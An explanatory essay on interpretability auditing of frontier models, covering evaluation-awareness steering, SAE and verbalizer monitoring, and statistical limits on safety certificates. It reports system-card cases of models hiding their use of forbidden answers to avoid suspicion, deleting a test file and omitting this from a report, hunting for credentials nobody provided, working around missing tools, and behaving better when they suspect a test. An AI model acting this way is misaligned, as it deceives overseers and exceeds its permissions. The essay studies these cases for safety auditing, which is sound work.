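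An auditor can probably learn more from a tool's failures in these audits than from its successes. If a tool often misses behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, an auditor has little reason to be reassured when it finds nothing in a frontier model. A success is weaker evidence of how the tool will perform on a frontier model, because it may depend on the documents used to plant the behaviour or on knowing which layer to read.

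Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that hides its objective perfectly behaves in tests just like a model that has none. Behavioural tools did best in AuditBench, but that does not refute the argument, because every target had a planted behaviour and most revealed it under some prompt. AuditBench does count against assuming that white-box tools can overcome this limit, since on average they made the auditing agent less successful on the models that best resisted confession.

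Testing auditors on more clean models would make the results much easier to apply. If an auditor cleared 59 different clean models in a row, that would be reasonable evidence that its false-alarm rate on models of that kind is below 5%, because an auditor with a 5% rate would clear all 59 less than 5% of the time. That many audits would take a human team far too long, but AuditBench's agent has already completed more than 11,000 investigations.

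## What developers have found inside frontier models before release

Auditors of a new frontier model don't know in advance what problems it has, so they have to use another method to confirm anything suspicious that an interpretability tool finds, and they don't learn what the tool missed. Most public examples of such audits come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models about their capabilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, has sections on probing for evaluation awareness and steering against it. The cards for two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, describe similar experiments and several investigations of odd behaviour.

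### Steering Claude Opus 4.6 away from test recognition

Anthropic wanted to know how Opus 4.6 would behave if it were less inclined to suspect a test. The researchers recorded its activations on pairs of prompts, one about a test and one not, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction v_ℓ at every layer ℓ. In one pair, the first prompt described the Assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as simply having a conversation. They then pushed the activations the other way while the model ran:

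h′_ℓ = h_ℓ − 0.1 · c · v_ℓ

The constant c is the same for all layers. At a strength of 1, the push would be about as long as a typical activation in the middle layer. The researchers could use a strength of up to about 0.1 before the model began to produce strange output.

They tried four directions of this kind, along with controls made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In automated audits, only the testing-versus-conversation direction made a clear difference. Steering with it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful system prompts. It still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

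This may mean that ordinary tests make Opus 4.6 look more resistant to misuse than it will be with real users. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and ordinary tests would not overstate its resistance. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Steering the model on real harmful requests would help, because a drop in refusals would suggest that the direction also helps the model refuse real misuse.

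Steering had little or no effect on most other tests. The model still almost never misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, and it almost never flattered users or cooperated with requests to mislead them. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, did not change significantly, even when the researchers suppressed directions related to refusal. They therefore found no evidence that the model was hiding this knowledge.

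These results are less reassuring because the steering did not remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic checked for this in the blackmail test using an early version of its natural language autoencoder (NLA) verbalizer, which describes activations in words. Steering almost eliminated open mentions of a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions still indicated unstated suspicion at fairly high rates. The low blackmail rate after steering may therefore still reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

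It is also unclear how common the suspicion was to begin with. The card reports very high rates of unstated suspicion on the blackmail test without steering, but in May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged fewer blackmail transcripts than openly mentioned a test, even though both analyses sampled and flagged transcripts in the same way. The second analysis's grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A difference in graders or verbalizers may explain the gap, in which case the measured rate depends heavily on the tool.

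Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, which it called its most advanced model to date. This time it used three directions, one each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

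Anthropic notes that the steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison is conservative, because steering would probably make the older models look worse too. But it is only relative, and an auditor deciding whether Mythos Preview is safe enough needs to know how it behaves when it does not suspect a test at all.

### Unstated suspicion in Mythos Preview

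In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a piece about the earlier card, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise more tests and mention fewer of them. The Mythos Preview card attempts to measure both. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites the card as reporting rates of 6.5% for unstated awareness and 0.8% for stated awareness.

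These are shares of the model's turns in automated audits, after Anthropic removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. A grader read the model's text for open mentions of a test. The researchers also ran the verbalizer on one token per turn, the colon just before the model's reply, where the model often stores information about what it will say. They classified the turns as follows:

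| Classification | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness in the text or the activations | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the text, the activations or both | 7.6% |

Apollo's two figures add up to 7.3%. The card divides the 7.6% total into awareness found only in the text, only in the activations, or in both, so the remaining 0.3 points may be turns where both methods found it. The ambiguous turns matter more, because the total would be 17% if they all involved awareness.

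The rate also depends on whether Anthropic counts turns or conversations. Unstated awareness appeared at some point in 28.7% of conversations. This is about what one would expect if every conversation had five turns and each turn had an independent 6.5% chance of showing it (1 − 0.935⁵ = 28.5%). An auditor comparing two models therefore has to use the same unit for both.

As a control, Anthropic ran the same analysis on 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude for coding. Of about 2,700 turns, seven (roughly 0.3%) showed unstated awareness and none showed stated awareness. The difference from 6.5% is large enough to suggest that the verbalizer responds to something about the tests. However, coding sessions usually have lower stakes than some of the audits, such as one in which a simulated user asked the model to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic accepts that false readings could be more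 common in real conversations with higher stakes.

The researchers also built a probe from the difference in mean activations between prompts that did and did not describe a test. It was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. As examples of unstated awareness, they give four transcripts that the verbalizer flagged and the probe scored in its top 5%. Agreement on a few examples is weak support, because two unrelated methods that flag 5% and 6.5% of turns would both flag about 33 turns in every 10,000 by chance.

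Even if the readings are right, unstated awareness may not have changed the model's behaviour much. It was most common in scenarios about shutdown, highly autonomous agents, and the discovery of dangerous information, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on those scenarios. The steering results are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour, although they come from an earlier version of the model.

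### From replies in Russian to faulty training data

The language-switching case ended with evidence that anyone with access to the training data could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. When one user wrote about sitting awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian.

The verbalizer had already described the text as Russian at the word "next", before the text mentioned vodka. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent for Russia became active at the same word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which suggests that the mention of vodka was not the reason.

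They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This counts against the objection that the verbalizer mentions foreign languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data included prompts that had been translated into English, with answers left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language from small clues in the English. They looked for data like this and found it.

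This is good evidence because the faulty data exists whether or not the verbalizer is reliable. It does not quite prove that the data caused the behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to train the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stopped. The finding also does not show that they needed the verbalizer, because they might have guessed the cause from the replies alone.

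Anthropic used a much simpler method on Mythos Preview, searching the model's training data for phrases and commands that appeared in its bad behaviour. In some cases, it found examples that had rewarded very similar actions. Anthropic had less success using the model's internal representations to explain how training had changed its behaviour, partly because the effect of steering a latent often changed during training. An auditor with access to the training data should probably search it first, and use a verbalizer when there is no obvious phrase to search for.

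### A miscalculation that looked like deception

In another investigation of Opus 4.6, researchers formed a suspicion using one interpretability tool and corrected it using another. They gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model said that the tool had returned 491. SAE latents for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was lying about the result.

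The developers traced the answer with an attribution graph. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and latents for "ends in 91" were active before it called the tool. When it reported the result, it attended to both its own answer and the tool's, but its own had more influence. This suggested that the model had mixed up the two sources and had not planned to mislead anyone.

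The deception latents became active only after the model had written "491". The verbalizer also produced descriptions of a deceptive response at that point but not before. Anthropic concludes that the model detected the discrepancy after writing the answer and represented that answer as misleading.

An auditor who checked which latents were active, but not when, could have reported that Opus 4.6 lied deliberately. The case suited circuit tracing unusually well because the question concerned a single number. The graph cannot show how often Opus 4.6 misreports tool results for this reason, or whether it would misreport them deliberately in another case.

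### Monitoring Mythos Preview during training

Those investigations began with behaviour somebody had already noticed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used SAE latents to look for problems in transcripts from training. The researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a story about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

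In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. In another, the model lacked a tool for running shell commands, so it opened the application finder and ran them from there. In a third, a latent for guilt was active while the model emptied some files that it had no tool to delete. The missing tool was a bug in the training task, and Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

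These are real problems that a developer can fix, and anyone can confirm them by reading the transcripts. Anthropic presents them as a few of many examples. But the card doesn't report what share of problems the method missed, and the number of flagged transcripts can't reveal it, because the method always flags the top 1%, however well or badly the model behaves. One way to estimate that share would be to collect problems found by other means, such as complaints from staff, and count how many the latents had flagged. If staff reported 40 destructive actions and the latents had flagged 10 of them, the method would have missed 75%. This estimate would still leave out any problems that nobody noticed.

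Two other transcripts from the same card show why an absence of worrying latents is weak evidence. In the first, researchers had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. It used the answer without saying so and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic concludes the search was probably an accident.

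In the second case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and did not mention this in its report. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader who might check the result, although the model never wrote about one. The SAE had no active latents for this. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the concept. If so, the SAE could also have missed a plan in the database case, and the search may not have been an accident.

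The verbalizer could also be wrong about the grader. The instructions in the second case said that most of the reward came from making failing tests pass, so the prompt already contained the idea of grading. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

Steering helped with some of the other cases, but its results were complicated. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Suppressing a latent for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour, as its label would suggest, and the model went about the task in an ordinary way instead. Amplifying the same latent also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate steering made the bad behaviour more common and stronger steering made it less common. An auditor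 who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a latent does.

### What later cards and other developers report

In the summaries of its later system cards, Anthropic bases its main conclusions on comparisons and behaviour. In the summary for Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026), it starts from the assessment that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. It then reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anyone checking that conclusion would also have to check the evidence on Fable 5.

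In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. It made the change because of what models had done rather than a discovery in their activations. An auditor should therefore not assume that interpretability tools will give the earliest warning of a serious problem, though this case does not show that the tools had failed.

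Other developers' published work is less like a search for unknown problems. In the o3 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo edited the model's chain of thought, not its activations. Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini read activations, but they are designed to detect a danger the developers had already identified. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs could eventually produce cases like the Russian one, because it is also meant to trace unwanted behaviour to a cause.

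### Outside reviews of the evidence

Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it suspected a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. According to the system card, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic could investigate the effect of the model's suspicion by steering the model. Three months later, Apollo was still asking for outside evaluators to have equivalent access.

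Other reviewers worked from the published cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model and relied on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are too confident, but it does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

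Shared assumptions are also a concern for much of the internal evidence. The verbalizer is a copy of a Claude model, and Claude models also graded its descriptions for Opus 4.6 and sorted the flagged transcripts for Mythos Preview. If all of them tend to interpret a strange scenario as a safety test, their agreement adds little evidence. The 186 descriptions that people graded by hand provide only a partial check, because they test whether the Claude grader interpreted the verbalizer's descriptions correctly but not whether those descriptions match the activations.

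Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, and does not evaluate the models. According to Simula, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users at the time because of a US export control directive, so outsiders could not have repeated even the tests that require only prompts and replies.

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions external testing by METR whose results matched one of Anthropic's assessments. Such agreement is useful, but testers cannot use it to confirm what a latent or a verbalizer's description means unless they also have the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models. To check the readings from Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, they would need Anthropic to give them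 access to those models' activations.

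## How far a finding supports a certificate

Access to a frontier model's activations would let outsiders repeat a developer's analysis, but they would still have to decide what the results prove. Certifying something about a model means stating a claim with evidence and an error bound that a third party can check. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the evidence under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Better access would solve the first problem, but whether it solves the second depends largely on whether the claim is that something is present in the model or absent from it.

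### Presence and absence

One well-confirmed finding is enough to show that something is present, but the auditor should claim only what it supports. If suppressing a direction makes a model misbehave more in tests, and suppressing random directions does not, the auditor can claim that the direction affects how this version of the model behaves on the prompts tested. To call the direction "test recognition", the auditor also needs evidence about what activates it.

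An empty search is only as informative as the search was likely to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden objective, and d the chance that the search would find one. If the search finds nothing, and would always find nothing in a clean model, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem and a search would detect that problem 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the detection rate is 12%, the success rate of the audit agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no training data, the chance falls only to 8.9%. Repeating the search helps if the misses are random, but not if the tool reads the wrong layer, because every run will then fail for the same reason.

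An auditor can estimate d only from models whose hidden property is already known, and has to assume that the new model's property is about as easy to find. In their study of deception detectors, Smith and colleagues explain why this assumption is doubtful for deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name without considering what the user will believe. A detector that catches this model might miss one that plans its lies in order to mislead the user. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on planned lies, not that they will fail.

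Research has also shown that someone, including the supplier, can train a model to defeat such tools, so a detection rate measured on other models may not apply to the one being audited.

### Ten bad transcripts in a million

Even a known detection rate can support much less than it seems to. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and an auditor runs it on a million transcripts, of which ten are bad:

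| | Bad | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The probe would usually catch nine or ten of the bad transcripts, but we would expect only about one in 1,050 flagged transcripts to be bad. A flagged transcript would be 95 times as likely to be bad as innocent only if bad and innocent transcripts were equally common, and here innocent ones are far more common.

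The auditor could not tell from the number of flags whether any of the transcripts were bad. If none of the million were bad, the probe would still flag about 10,000, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100, so ten bad transcripts would make no visible difference.

The auditor therefore has to check the flagged transcripts some other way. At five minutes each, a person would need about 830 hours to read them. Suppose a language model reads them first and keeps 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the innocent ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 109 transcripts remain, eight or nine of them bad, and a person can read those in a little over nine hours. Once someone has confirmed a bad transcript, the transcript itself is the evidence that the model misbehaved, so the probe's error rate no longer matters to that claim.

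The auditor still could not certify that none of the unflagged transcripts were bad, because the chance that the probe caught all ten bad ones is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

### No hits in 300 cases

Sampling can put an upper limit on how common a problem is. Suppose an auditor draws 300 transcripts at random from a model's real use and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all transcripts were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore state with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

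This assumes that the tool misses nothing. If it catches only a share d of bad transcripts, the limit for n transcripts is roughly

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / (n · d)

With 300 transcripts, the limit is 2% if the tool catches half the bad cases and 10% if it catches a tenth. An auditor who doesn't know what share of bad cases the tool catches can't state a limit. The auditor also needs to check for false alarms, since a probe that wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts would flag about three of the 300.

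A rate below 1% may not be reassuring either, because it allows for up to 10,000 bad transcripts in a million. If only ten in a million were bad, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 99.7% of the time. An auditor with a perfect tool would need to check about 300,000 transcripts and find no bad ones to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

The limit also applies only to use that resembles the sample. Transcripts from tests could give a badly misleading limit for a model that behaves better when a conversation looks like a test. Transcripts from real use avoid that problem, but 300 conversations with one customer are not 300 independent cases, and a sample from March is weak evidence about a new kind of customer in June. If a model would misbehave only in a situation that has not yet come up, no sample of past transcripts will contain that misbehavior.

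### Amodei's "brain scan"

These limits would matter less if auditors had a tool with a high detection rate for almost any problem. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for such a tool, a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

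The longer forecast extends to between 2030 and 2035, so today's results can't refute it, and the field has moved quickly. Anthropic's researchers published natural language autoencoders only a year after the essay. The 2027 goal looks much harder to meet, because nobody has published a detection rate for problems in a released frontier model, and the rates for planted behaviours are often low.

In a footnote, Amodei adds a condition that any certificate would need to meet. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data researchers keep out of training to measure performance fairly. He therefore argues that developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results, and should not use those results too often to decide how to change training.

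A certificate should state how many other versions of the model the developer scanned, because repeated retraining and scanning can let a bad model pass even when the developer means well. Suppose a scan catches 80% of bad models, and a developer retrains a model until one version passes. If ten versions are all bad and the scan's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

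In 2025, Amodei opposed mandating such scans because it was unclear what a law should require. Instead, he wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability. In January 2026, he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that problems could arise in training and not show up in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, he still saw "model neuroscience" as a way to manage the risk.

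By June, Amodei wanted more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for government power to block a model's release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. His list of requirements does not mention interpretability. This fits his earlier view that nobody knew how to write a rule requiring it, but it leaves testers to assess loss of control without the scan he had hoped for.

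### Nanda's case for several layers

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to Amodei's first essay within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda agrees that outputs are unreliable, but objects that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools have errors too, and nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%.

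His pessimism is mainly about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and doubts that current research will meet it with any method, including behavioural tests. He expects earlier systems to be much easier to evaluate. He also corrected his post to say that Amodei had not quite claimed interpretability was the only reliable path. Both think the tools are worth having, and they disagree mostly about how good the tools can become.

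One commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way around the problem of proving that deception is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. The idea is sound in principle, but at present it would weaken the model too much. Replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction made it much less capable.

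According to a further comment, evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince other people that the model was deceptive. This matters more for a certificate than for research, because a certificate is meant for people who did not investigate the model. They are more likely to accept evidence they can read for themselves, such as the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian.

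Nanda instead proposes using interpretability as one layer among several. A weak tool can add a lot if it fails on different cases from the other layers. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models and a probe misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of bad models get past both. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. An auditor therefore has to measure how much the misses overlap on known cases before multiplying the two miss rates.

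Neel Nanda has since become more practical but no more optimistic about guarantees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". Quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a system was not being deceptive, and did not think anything else could either. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness as an example of a simple method that worked better than complex ones.

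In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research organisation FAR.AI says it is very difficult to see a path to high confidence in a model's alignment without effective lie detection, and accepts that the research is not yet advanced enough. If both FAR.AI and Nanda are right, an auditor cannot reach high confidence for now, however many layers they use.

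### The complex-systems objection

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that trying to explain models through their parts is misguided. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp is unlikely to capture a model that fills terabytes. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. The article cites a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

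This is a strong argument against certifying that a model lacks a property just because a readable explanation does not include it. For example, the parts that researchers prune from an attribution graph could contain the unusual case. The argument is much weaker against claims that a property is present, because an auditor can show that one direction affects a model's behaviour without explaining the rest of the model.

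The article recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Probes and steering work in much this way, and the misuse probes that developers now use support this recommendation. However, the article also calls for researchers to both assess and engineer models at this level, which conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep the test separate from training. If a developer has adjusted a model's representation of honesty, an auditor can't treat a good reading from that representation as independent evidence.

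### Claims that governance demands

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws and policies, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They conclude that rules increasingly call for evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, but that independent testers usually lack the access needed to supply it. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias. In their view, showing the absence of deception or hidden objectives also requires internal evidence, but they do not think interpretability is mature enough to establish this on its own.

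One objection is that regulators already certify aircraft and medical devices from tests that give probabilities, not proofs. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that engineers understand the failures comparatively well. Unlike a wing, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested, so test conversations may be much weaker evidence about later conversations than test flights are about later flights.

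They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts which prompts lead to the behaviour, with an AUC of at least 0.95
- an experiment that disables the components responsible and weakens the behaviour by a set amount
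- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, with a fixed computing budget, and publishes the result whether or not it matches the original. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models.

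The fixed thresholds and compulsory publication would prevent much selective reporting. The probe threshold is less useful than it looks, because a probe can have an AUC above 0.95 and still miss most bad cases at a low false-positive rate, as the probe in *AgentDecept* did. Seth and Sankarapu also cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures appear to come from the Apollo probe, which did much worse once Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold.

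A more basic limitation is that the pilot tests whether a model has a good behaviour. It excludes claims that a verifier cannot check on a set of examples, so it would not show that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say this kind of claim most needs internal evidence. A model could refuse to help with weapons for exactly the reasons its developer gives and still have an objective that nobody has looked for.

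Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence could prove as fragile as the behavioural evidence it is meant to supplement. They would reconsider their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if the pilots showed that it was no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing safe models from deceptive ones. If verifiers cannot reproduce the internal evidence well enough, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims developers must support rather than accept weaker proof of the same claims.
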